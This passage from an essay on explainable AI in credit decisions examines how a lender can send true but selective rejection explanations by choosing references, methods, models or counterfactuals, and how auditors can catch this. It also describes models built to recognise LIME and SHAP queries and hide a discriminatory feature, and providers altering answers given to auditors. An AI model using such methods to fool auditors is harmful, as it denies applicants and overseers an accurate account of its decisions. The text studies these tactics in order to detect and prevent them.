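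A fixed penalty also deters the bank less when the claim it wants to avoid is larger. If the letter about the address could lead to a joint claim worth €2 million, with the same probabilities as before, the bank would save €90,000 by citing income. That is more than the penalty, so no detection rate would be high enough to deter it. A penalty that grew with the size of the avoided claim would not have this weakness.

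Honest letters would also affect the model itself. A bank that expects to pay €1,000 each time it rejects someone over an address has a reason to drop the address from its formula, unless using it earns the bank more than that. Selective letters reduce the expected payment to €100, so the bank has less reason to drop the address.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

Bordt and colleagues compare an explanation with the reasons a human expert gives. People come to trust an expert who has often made good judgments and explained them well, and an expert who wants to keep that trust has a reason to be accurate. That reason holds only if the exchange continues. A rejected applicant usually gets one letter and then tries another bank, so the bank loses nothing with this applicant by being selective about the reasons it gives.

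A mortgage broker who sends the bank a hundred clients a year is in a better position because they can compare letters and take their business elsewhere. A consumer group that collects letters could do the same. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 selective letters a year, and outsiders have a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting the selection in each. The chance that they expose at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the letters save the bank €900,000, exposure would have to cost it more than about €1.4 million in lost business to make the practice unprofitable. A large bank might well lose that much in a scandal, but a lender that can carry on under a new name might not.

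A bank can also protect its reputation by sending an inaccurate letter. Ahn and colleagues found that people favoured explanations that fitted what they already believed. In the loan scenario, participants often named income or employment as obviously critical, and a few dismissed every demographic feature as irrelevant to the AI's decision. Customers with these expectations would think well of a bank that cites income and badly of one that admits to using addresses. If nobody checks the letters, the bank therefore has another reason to cite income.

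### Whom to compare the applicant with

Instead of choosing between sentences, the bank can report Shapley values, which look more objective, and still decide which features stand out by choosing the reference dataset. The table shows the rejected applicant's scores against seven references, all calculated correctly with the same formula.

| Reference | Income | Debt | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 111, score 90 | −50 | 0 | −10 |
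| Input 110, score 80 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 011, score 40 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Input 000, score 20 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| All five approved inputs | −36 | +8 | −6 |
| All eight inputs | −22.5 | +7.5 | −5 |
| The four inputs outside area A | −22.5 | +7.5 | 0 |

Income accounts for 50 of the 60 missing points when the applicant is compared with profile 111. When the comparison is with 011, the address accounts for all of the missing points and income for none. The bank could defend 110 as the profile of a good customer, and the applicant could defend 011 as the profile of the successful applicant with the lowest score.

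The last row is the hardest to object to, because a branch that serves only people outside area A might use its own customers as the reference without meaning to hide anything. The scores for income and debt would be the same as with all eight inputs, but the score for the address would drop to zero, because nobody in the comparison has a different one. Bordt and colleagues construct a similar case with two population groups, which could be men and women. When they compare a person only with that person's own group instead of with everyone, the attribution shifts almost entirely from one feature to another.

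*Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the term "disagreement without error" for attributions that differ but are both valid. Its example is a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. Each number gets half the credit if the reference sets both to 0, but the second number gets all of it if the reference sets only that number to 0. The scores differ because the references do, so on this view a provider should always state the reference along with the scores.

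That would be enough for a data scientist, who can try another reference, but it helps the applicant much less. A letter could give the scores −50 and 0 and note that the comparison is with applicant 110. It would be complete and accurate, but only someone who already suspected that the address mattered would know to ask for a comparison with 011.

### Different methods and models

Bordt and colleagues tested how far explanations of ordinary models differ when nobody is trying to manipulate them. They trained boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then explained the prediction for one person with two versions of SHAP, with LIME, and with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, which they converted into scores. The SHAP method for trees gave a large score to the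 person's age, while DiCE gave its largest score to capital gains.

This comparison shows that the methods can disagree sharply, but not how often they do. Bordt and colleagues show the same charts for the first six people in their test data, but do not count how many disagreements would change the main reason. On newer census data, they found that one person's SHAP and LIME scores were similar in some respects and different in others, which they consider typical.

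Bordt and colleagues' results on credit data are more directly relevant to the loan dispute. For every person in the German Credit dataset, which describes borrowers by 20 features, they report more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of a common black-box model. The rejected applicant has two one-feature counterfactuals, so hiding one leaves the bank with the other. A bank with a hundred can avoid explanations that mention an awkward feature and still have many to choose from.

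Goethals and colleagues ran several counterfactual algorithms on one rejected applicant in another credit dataset. Two algorithms each changed a single feature, but not the same one. Another changed all 14, and one found no counterfactual. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. For this applicant, however, four features appear only in the explanation that changes all 14, and a bank would have trouble presenting that explanation as helpful.

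Counterfactual explanations also depend on the kind of model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit data using boosted trees, then checked them on a logistic regression that made the same decision about that person. The models had similar accuracy, 76% and 74%, but fewer than half of the counterfactuals worked for both. An applicant might therefore spend a year following the bank's advice, only to find that it no longer applied because the bank had replaced its model.

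On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions of disease progression, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast tumour data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier trained on the true diagnoses were hard to tell from those of one trained on random labels. The explanations were not necessarily wrong, since they describe what a model computes, not whether it has learned anything. An accuracy test would have distinguished the two classifiers, since their accuracies were 96% and 36%.

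Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how common such differences are. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons between models that made the same predictions, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Rankings were mostly similar between models of the same kind, but often differed between trees and linear models. One cause is that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model never depends on the other features, so it cannot reflect an interaction that a tree has learned. The 35.4% figure may overstate the problem for rejection letters, because the correlation covers the whole ranking and a letter gives only the top few reasons. Two models can have the same top reasons and still have a low correlation because they rank the unimportant features differently.

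A bank could use this freedom in the six-input town, where nobody with a low income lives in area A. The formula and the rule "approve high incomes" make the same decisions there. When approval is explained with the town's six inputs as the reference, the formula gives the rejected applicant −56 percentage points for income, +3 for debt and −14 for area. The rule gives −67 for income and zero for the other two. If the bank switched from the formula to the rule, every resident would get the same decision as before, but area would disappear from every explanation. The new explanations would also be faithful, even though the bank would still favour residents of area A just as much.

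A bank can thus get a convenient explanation through choices that any developer has to make. Researchers have also deliberately built biased models that look fair under standard explanation methods.

### Would a fixed method and reference help?

A regulator could take the choice away from the bank by prescribing one method and one reference for everybody. Bordt and colleagues object that there is no principled way to pick them, because no explanation of a complicated model is uniquely correct. This is true, but a rule can be useful without being uniquely correct. Accounting standards could also have been different, but they still make it harder for a company to choose its depreciation method after seeing its profits. If the bank had to commit to a reference before receiving applications, it could not tailor the comparison to each applicant.

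Shanklin and colleagues argue that because a rejection notice has to explain why the applicant fell short, it should compare the applicant with people the lender approved, preferably those close to the approval cutoff. US rules on these notices do not prescribe a single method. The official guidance gives two examples, which compare the applicant either with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants.

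For the rejected applicant, these two examples can lead to different letters. Only input 011 scores exactly 40, and a comparison with it makes the address the sole reason. A comparison with all applicants puts income first, at −22.5. The result also depends on how one reads "slightly". If scores up to 50 count, the reference also includes input 100, and the average becomes −20 for income and −5 for area. A workable rule would therefore have to define the reference down to the number of points.

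If lenders can choose the reference, they may pick one further from the line. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure allows several references, but the published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. If the eight inputs are equally common, that profile is 111, and using it as the reference attributes far more to income than to the address.

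A fixed method can also leave out what the applicant most needs to know. In Shanklin and colleagues' risk-score example, a missed payment adds 3 points, recent credit inquiries add 2.5, and a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4, but only in combination. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points evenly between those two factors, so a letter with two reasons cites the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the record of credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item in the letter. If that record were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

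Reporting only what several methods agree on would also limit the bank's discretion. The regional explanations of Herbinger and colleagues serve this purpose, since they trace disagreement between methods to how each one fills in missing features and treats interactions. Splitting the bank's applicants by debt removes the interaction, so methods that use the same reference mostly agree within each group. But 011 and 111 are both in the low-debt group, and the bank could still choose either as the reference. Agreement between methods shows that the calculation does not depend on the method, but not that the bank has chosen a fair comparison.

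The regulator could instead require several explanations in each letter. This would help the rejected applicant, who would receive both counterfactuals, but if someone had more than a hundred, the bank could hide the revealing one among the rest. If the number were limited, someone would again have to decide which to include, and even a strict rule for choosing them would not stop a bank in the six-input town from changing its model.

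### Human reasons and readable models

A loan officer who rejects an applicant because they dislike the applicant's neighbourhood can also write that the income was too low. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) cites Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, who argues that people are not very good at explaining their decisions either, and that it might be better to judge an AI system by observing its outputs over time.

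Replacing the model with a loan officer would not guarantee honest reasons, because the officer may not know why the application seemed weak. Someone can question the officer, perhaps under oath, but cannot resubmit the application with a different address and expect a fresh judgment, because the officer will remember the first one. The model's judgment is not affected by earlier applications, so anyone the bank allows to submit made-up ones could test the explanation about income and look for others. This is why Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to query the model directly.

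In some disputes, observing a system's outputs over time is no substitute for an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) treats explanations, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees as separate tools for holding a system to account. When an applicant disputes a loan rejection, statistics on a thousand loans can show that the lender approves fewer people from one area, but they can't establish what was to blame for that particular rejection.

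Bordt and colleagues note that courts expect human witnesses to tell the truth, and argue that an explanation algorithm cannot do this because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. Their argument is strongest against rankings and shares. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because this applicant would in fact have been approved with an address in area A. The bank can leave that fact out, but anyone who obtains the score for 011 can prove it. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that post-hoc explanations are incontestable "to a certain degree" therefore holds for "income was the main reason" but not for "only a higher income would have helped".

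If the bank used a readable model and published it, the bank would lose much of its freedom. The applicant could use the formula to work out both counterfactuals in a minute, so the bank would gain nothing by sending selective letters. Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism would not apply to readable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting. Goethals and colleagues also leave the question to future work.

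The six-input town gives one reason for caution. "Approve high incomes" is a model as readable as any, and the bank could publish it without embarrassment. Publishing its model would prevent the bank from misdescribing it, but the bank could still choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose features sound most innocent.

### Lenders who would rather not know

All this assumes that the bank knows about the address and decides not to mention it, but the bank may prefer not to find out. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, whether to see an explanation of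 it.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants looked at the predictions but only about 45% looked at the explanations. According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed $0.50 bonus and the other received $1.00 only on repayment. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, particularly when the experimenters had presented it as a check for the influence of race and gender.

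The gap between the two groups almost vanished when Chan removed the demographic information, so it is unlikely that the people on the repayment bonus simply wanted less to read. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants became more likely to override its recommendation, which could reduce their own bonus. Avoiding the explanation let them follow a profitable recommendation without feeling guilty. When other people could impose penalties on participants who had followed a biased recommendation, they set them 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part.

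Some of the low demand for explanations comes from people not realizing how an explanation would help them. In another experiment, which involved no conflict over fairness, Chan measured how much participants would pay to learn whether an employment gap had caused a borrower's high risk rating. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the rating, they should now ignore the rating. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters walked them through the reasoning. A bank that never examines its explanations may therefore be avoiding bad news, or it may not realize how they would help.

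The online participants had a dollar at stake and were receiving explanations, not sending them. Professional lenders have far more to gain from a profitable model, but they also have compliance departments that may force them to look. Still, the experiment suggests a weakness in the €50,000 penalty. If the penalty applies only to a bank that knowingly leaves out the address, the bank can escape it by never searching for counterfactuals that involve addresses. The bank could offer a respectable reason for restricting the search, since counterfactual software often lets users specify which features may change so that applicants do not receive advice they cannot follow. The same setting can keep a sensitive feature out of every explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a cruder version, in which a lender automatically discards explanations that reveal the use of illegal information.

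### Why recipients may not notice

A misleading explanation helps the bank only if people believe it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how well people notice persuasive explanations of wrong answers. They gave 205 people 40 questions from subjects such as medicine, business and law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

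| Basis of the rating | Average trust, right answer | Average trust, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Own prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases, and then trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Those who relied on what they already knew trusted wrong answers less than right ones, but still rated their trust in wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less persuasive.

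The study used general knowledge rather than loans, and it relied on what people reported, without observing what they did. Fan and colleagues also removed the least trustworthy explanations before the experiment, as a real deceiver presumably would. In some ways the bank has an easier task than the deceiver in this study. Its sentence about income is true, so there is no error to catch. A rejected applicant also doesn't already know how the formula works, and what they do know about loans makes income sound right.

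### When a duty to explain can harm customers

Mohammadi and colleagues ask whether forcing companies to explain more is always good for their customers. In their economic model, two companies sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. The companies choose how much to explain, then the product's quality, then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality, and all get some benefit from explanations. A policymaker sets a level of explanation, which can be compulsory or optional.

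In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, a compulsory level of explanation often makes society better off, but requiring full explanations can leave both companies and consumers worse off than a lower level would. If explanations are optional, companies can differ in how much they explain as well as in quality and price. This can spare them a price war that neither could sustain, and it gives customers with different tastes more choice. Companies lose this way to differ when both have to explain everything. Under some market conditions, optional explanations or no regulation at all do as well as a mandate.

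These results assume that explanations cost nothing to produce, and the model leaves out stolen trade secrets and attacks by people who have learned how the AI works. The most important assumption is that customers enjoy an explanation as part of the product, like fast service. The rejected applicant, however, wants it as evidence against the company that supplies it. Lenders in the model face no risk that a customer will use an explanation in court, so the model cannot show whether a mandate would make the bank more candid about the address.

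It does show that requiring more explanation can have downsides even when every explanation is honest. If the explanations are selective, customers could face those downsides and learn little. If a mandate specifies only how much a bank must explain, the bank could comply by sending a long, accurate letter about the applicant's income.

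## What an auditor can verify

A rule about the length of rejection letters won't make the bank mention the address, so an auditor has to check what the letters leave out. How much the auditor can establish depends on access. A consumer group may have only the letters that applicants share with it, while a regulator may be able to submit made-up applications or inspect the bank's code and data.

### Letters that applicants have shared

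Suppose a consumer group collects letters from many applicants, along with the details in their applications. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what such a group can check. It defines a local explanation as a region of inputs around the case plus a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions inside that region. Anchors fit this definition because they predict the same decision throughout a region. LIME and gradient explanations fit it implicitly, with a linear formula as the rule. The group can therefore test one applicant's explanation on other applicants who fall within its region.

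Two quantities measure how well the explanations do:

Local loss = share of the cases in an explanation's region where its rule and the model disagree

Explainability loss = share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of γ or more

The auditor chooses the tolerance γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count the explanations whose local loss reaches γ instead of averaging the losses, because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

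Suppose the bank tells every rejected applicant that a low income means rejection, and gives accurate explanations to everyone it approves. The rejection explanation's region contains all four low-income inputs, and the rule is wrong about one of them, 011, so its local loss is 25%. If the eight inputs are equally common, three eighths of applicants receive this explanation, so the explainability loss is 37.5% with a tolerance of 10% and zero with a tolerance of 30%. A group with 80 letters would have about ten from applicants with input 011, so it would soon notice that the rule has exceptions.

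This audit is easy because the region covers half of all applicants. If a region covers a share λ of cases, the group needs an average of 1/λ letters to get one from inside it. With a region that covers one case in a thousand, 10,000 letters provide about ten test cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which an auditor with fewer than roughly 1/λ letters misjudges the explainability loss at least a third of the time. Combining letters from many regions does not help, because in their construction a handful of letters from one region contains no information about whether its rule is accurate. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of letters proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is possible.

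Regions can be extremely small when a model has many features. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, cases are split equally among three concentric spheres. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. Because the spheres curve, a linear rule can separate the outer sphere from the middle one only within a small patch. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation with a ball-shaped region either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where *d* is the number of features. That limit is one case in 81 with five features, one in 19,683 with ten, and one in about 1.16 billion with 20. No lender has enough customers to audit an explanation of the 20-feature model.

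In a credit file with 20 features, where real applicants do not lie on a sphere, a rule such as "low income outside area A means rejection" may still cover a large share of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be both useful and auditable for tables with few features. For images, however, the region where a saliency map holds probably contains hardly any other photographs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations therefore applies to complex data with many features, and a short credit file may well be an exception.

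Shapley values do not fit this definition, because they come with neither a region nor a rule. A group that collected SHAP scores could check little more than whether they add up. The method also cannot detect omissions. If the statement "With an income of at least €40,000, you would have received the loan" is true, it passes every test against other applicants' letters, whatever it leaves out.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group with no information about the model or the explanation method cannot show that a provider picked a convenient counterfactual, because any letter could have come from some combination of model and method. The group can check more if the bank has said what kind of model it uses. In one of the paper's examples, a model approves one gender only above an income of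 50,000 and the other only below it. Its letters would advise some people to earn more and others to earn less. A bank that claimed to use a linear model could not have sent both kinds of letter, because in a linear model more income moves everyone's score in the same direction. This check would not expose the bank in the loan dispute, since the linear surrogate of its formula makes the same eight decisions.

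A group can also ignore the letters' explanations and compute its own from the recorded decisions. This usually means training a mimic, a model that reproduces those decisions, and running SHAP or LIME on it. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news outlet The Markup. Several mimics had similar accuracy (69% to 72%), but SHAP ranked the features differently for different mimics. Amazon could therefore have blamed any awkward finding on the choice of mimic.

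Their own method, Rule of Thumb, fits one additive formula to all the recorded decisions, in which each feature value contributes a learned number. The method hides random subsets of the features during fitting, so each contribution reflects how much knowing that value should change a person's expectation of the decision. Like the mimic-based audit, it found that being an Amazon brand mattered most. It also found that products sold by Amazon itself ranked differently, which the earlier analysis had missed.

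Rawal and colleagues present this result as harder to dispute because it involves no mimic. But an additive formula is also a modelling choice, and it cannot represent an interaction like the bank's 20HL term. The method measures what predicts a decision, so it can give a score to a feature that the model ignores, as observational Shapley values can. A score for the address would justify an investigation but would not prove that the bank uses addresses.

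### Submitting made-up applications

If the auditor can submit applications, they can settle whether the address mattered in the loan dispute by sending in the rejected applicant's file twice, once with each address.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor with this kind of access should ignore the bank's explanations. The auditor would have to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it, and could use the same queries to test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on an independent dataset. Some of these tests resemble explanation methods, but the auditor designs and runs them instead of the bank. Bordt and colleagues do not claim that queries can settle every legal question. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, supports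 their case against relying on explanations, concluding that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Their auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing only that feature would change at least some decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature, such as the applicant's address. If the address changes the decision in 5% of pairs, 59 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one such change.

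If a model is linear, an auditor can check whether it uses an applicant's address with a single query that returns a counterfactual explanation. The nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the model, because the shortest path from a rejected case to the approval boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. If the address doesn't change, it has no weight in the model.

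With a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether that path includes a test on the address and, if not, changes another feature to explore a different branch. On data about credit-card defaults, with trees up to 15 levels deep, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 54 queries to find a test on the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On census data, with trees up to nine levels deep, they needed 11 compared with 248.

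Anchors help the auditor less reliably. In the worst case they add no information beyond the decision itself, although typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed for the census data.

These reductions in queries depend on strong assumptions. The provider must answer truthfully, and the auditor must know what kind of model the provider uses. For the one-query audit, the counterfactual must also be the nearest input in straight-line distance, even if that means changing a yes/no feature by a fraction. Most counterfactual software tends to change few features, so it might change only the income even when the address has some weight. A bank that wanted to deceive the auditor could get the same result by excluding the address from the search.

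Yadav and colleagues also consider providers who give correct decisions but false explanations. The auditor could verify each explanation, but this can take more queries than testing without explanations. For example, checking an anchor's stated precision to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 740 queries, while testing the 59 pairs takes 118. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie, as do Bordt and colleagues.

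The bank's explanations are still of some use to an auditor. A bank has no reason to invent an explanation that incriminates it, so a letter that mentions the applicant's address gives the auditor a good place to start. And if the auditor's job is to establish whether the letters are accurate, the auditor needs the letters in order to check them against the bank's decisions.

### When the model knows it is being audited

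Query tests work only if the auditor gets the same answers as real applicants. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the library looked cleaner than the platform was.

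A bank could do something similar by altering a few of its answers to an auditor. If the auditor submits 400 applications, half from each of two groups, to compare their approval rates, the bank can reduce the measured gap by one percentage point by changing two answers.

To catch this, the auditor can include applications whose real outcomes are already known. If the bank cannot recognise these check queries, the chance of catching it is

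1 − (1 − m/n)^k

where the bank alters *m* of *n* answers and the auditor includes *k* checks. With two altered answers out of 400 and 20 checks, the chance is only 9.5%. If the bank had to alter 40 answers, it would be 88%.

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to force the bank to alter more of its answers. The bank must answer a much larger set of applications than the audit needs, and a cryptographic technique lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without the bank learning which ones. Because the bank cannot target only those answers, it must falsify many more to be reasonably sure of passing. The protocol requires no change to the bank's model and adds little computation for the auditor. Letters that real applicants have already received are a good source of check queries, because the bank would have to contradict its own earlier decisions to falsify those answers.

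### Cherry-picking that survives full access

With the code and data, an auditor can rerun the bank's explanation procedure and compare the result with the letter. Hinns and colleagues studied whether this would reveal a selective explanation. They define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it does not rank first, by the provider's own criterion, among all those that the chosen models and methods can produce. A fixed rule must break any ties.

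In their loan example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The table shows five changes that would each have led to approval. Distance here means straight-line distance after the features are scaled so that switching gender or type of job counts as 1.

| Counterfactual | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
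| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the provider's criterion is to change as few features as possible, e1 is the best explanation, and it shows that gender matters. A provider who wants to hide this can look at the five results first and then announce that the criterion was distance. e3 then ranks first by a narrow margin, and the provider's letter can recommend a permanent job and slightly more income. Distance is a standard criterion, so an auditor who reruns the procedure will find nothing wrong.

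Hinns and colleagues tried this with a random forest trained on census data. For each person, they generated ten counterfactuals with the program DiCE, using ten random seeds, and had the provider avoid any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to have chosen the closest counterfactual, the auditor found discrepancies within the first ten cases. When the provider claimed to have chosen the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found discrepancies in none of the first ten cases and eight of the first 100. The second criterion is easier to abuse because it produces many ties, so the provider can often choose a counterfactual that leaves those three attributes unchanged.

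Ten letters are too few for such an audit. If 8% of letters violate the stated criterion, a random sample of ten will miss them all 43% of the time. A sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

An auditor cannot reliably recognise selective explanations by their lower quality. Hinns and colleagues compared runs in which DiCE could change any feature with runs in which it could change only the non-sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, so chance affects the result about as much as the restriction does. An auditor who did not know the random seeds could not tell whether the bank had excluded the sensitive features or had been lucky.

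Even if the bank discloses every seed, rerunning the code shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the letter. The bank may have tried other seeds, methods or criteria and left them out of its account. The same problem applies to the model. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that training data and code do not reveal whether a provider picked a convenient model from many equally accurate ones, but a search plan registered in advance can.

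Bordt and colleagues note that full access still lets an auditor rule out tampering with the explanation software by the provider, retrain the system under other settings and run powerful tests of its decisions. But the auditor would struggle to argue that a network design that performs well is illegitimate, and may not have the staff to examine a system that a large team built. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that deeper access is especially important for detecting manipulation, because a developer can falsify an answer more easily than many layers of internal activity. The auditor also needs enough test cases and computing power to use that access.

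### Fixing the procedure in advance

The provider has less room to select an explanation if it must state its method before it sees any applications. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose every setting and random seed, and that regulators decide which seeds count, for instance by requiring results from a list of seeds fixed in advance. A limit on search time should be set in model evaluations rather than seconds, because a faster computer would otherwise give a different explanation. For Shapley values, the provider would also have to commit to a reference dataset. Hinns and colleagues think industries such as banking should agree on common standards for these choices.

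A procedure fixed in advance can still favour the bank. The rejected applicant has two counterfactuals that change one feature each, so choosing the one with the fewest changes leaves a tie. If the rule breaks ties by the order of the columns in the bank's file, income comes first and no letter mentions the address. Requiring the bank to report every tied counterfactual would solve this, although it could make some letters long.

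### Explanations that hold over a region

Another remedy is to require explanations that are correct for a stated region. Günther and colleagues showed that this can also make explanations informative about the model. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding such regions using only queries. Given an explanation and a quality standard, the method looks for the largest box around the case in which the explanation meets the standard with high probability. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) also sets bounds on where a local explanation is faithful. Larger regions would also help consumer groups, who could check the explanations with fewer letters.

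This requirement would change the letter in the loan dispute. "Low income means rejection" is right for three of the four inputs it covers, the exception being 011. Only two rules without exceptions cover the rejected applicant: "low income outside area A means rejection", and the same rule restricted to people with low debt. Both mention the address, so the bank would have to include it if the regulator demanded rules without exceptions, but could leave it out if the regulator accepted rules that are right for 75% of the inputs they cover.

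In the six-input town, even the strict version would fail if it applied only to real applicants. Nobody there has input 011, so "low income means rejection" has no exceptions among real applicants. The certificate would also have to cover made-up applications. Query-based certificates are only probabilistic, so they may miss rare exceptions.

### Proof that the bank ran the stated method

Banks may refuse to disclose a model because it is a trade secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) shows how a bank could prove that it computed an explanation correctly without revealing the model. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. With each decision, the bank then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model made the decision and that the stated method produced the explanation. The applicant can verify the proof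 on their computer without learning anything else about the weights.

ExpProof uses LIME, which needs random samples. The bank commits to one random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the system generates the samples from their sum, so neither side can rerun the method until it gives a convenient answer. To save computation, the proof shows only that the fitted formula is close to the best possible one, without repeating LIME's fitting step.

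In tests on three datasets, two of them about credit, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At that rate, a bank that sends 1,000 letters a year would need about 25 hours of computing. But the tests used small models, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees, and a larger model would probably take longer.

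The commitment also addresses the problem of special answers for auditors, because the bank would have to use the same model for everyone. But the proof doesn't show that the explanation method is suitable. For the rejected applicant, LIME makes the address look much less important when it explains the score than when it explains the decision. The bank could prove that it computed either explanation correctly, so someone else still has to decide which one it owes the applicant.

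Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system does not stop a bank from training a biased model to produce innocent explanations. Preventing this would require a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for XGBoost, and *ZK-Value* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to scores for training examples. A proof of training still would not show how many other models the bank trained and discarded.

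### Deceptive models and readable ones

A bank could also build a model that detects when an explanation method is querying it. LIME and SHAP query a model with many artificial inputs that don't resemble any real applicant. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this with models that discriminate when the input is realistic but use a harmless feature when it is artificial. LIME and SHAP then identify the harmless feature as the main reason for the model's decisions.

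Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb on such models for credit and criminal justice. In each of ten experiments, it ranked the hidden sensitive feature first for more than 89% of cases. SHAP and LIME did so for at most 5% of cases in all but one experiment. Rule of Thumb can identify the hidden feature because it uses only decisions about real cases.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses AXE, a method for scoring explanations that others have produced. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) In the paper's tests on a discriminatory model and on versions of it built to fool SHAP or LIME, AXE always gave the best score to the explanation that named the protected feature.

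Both tests used an attack that was already several years old, and a bank that knew about the new methods might design a better attack. The methods also don't protect against a letter that is true but selective, since the bank can write one without tampering with the model.

A published, readable model would make most of these precautions unnecessary, because the auditor would only have to check that the bank used it. A single letter with a decision that contradicts the model's formula would prove that the bank had not used it.

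### A procedure for the auditor

An auditor with query access and some power to demand documents could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim to test, such as "the address never changes a decision", and request the access, data and computing power that this test requires. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* recommends specifying all three together.
2. Have the bank commit to its model, explanation method, settings, seeds, reference dataset and tie-breaking rule before it learns which cases the audit will cover.
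3. Collect letters that real applicants have received, and mix their applications into the queries as checks.
4. Submit random pairs of applications that differ only in the suspect feature. If none of 59 pairs shows a change, the feature probably affects fewer than 5% of decisions in the population from which the pairs came. For small groups, repeat the test separately.
5. Draw at least 36 letters at random and rerun the stated procedure for each one. Then search again with no feature excluded, and look for counterfactuals that rank higher than the one in the letter.
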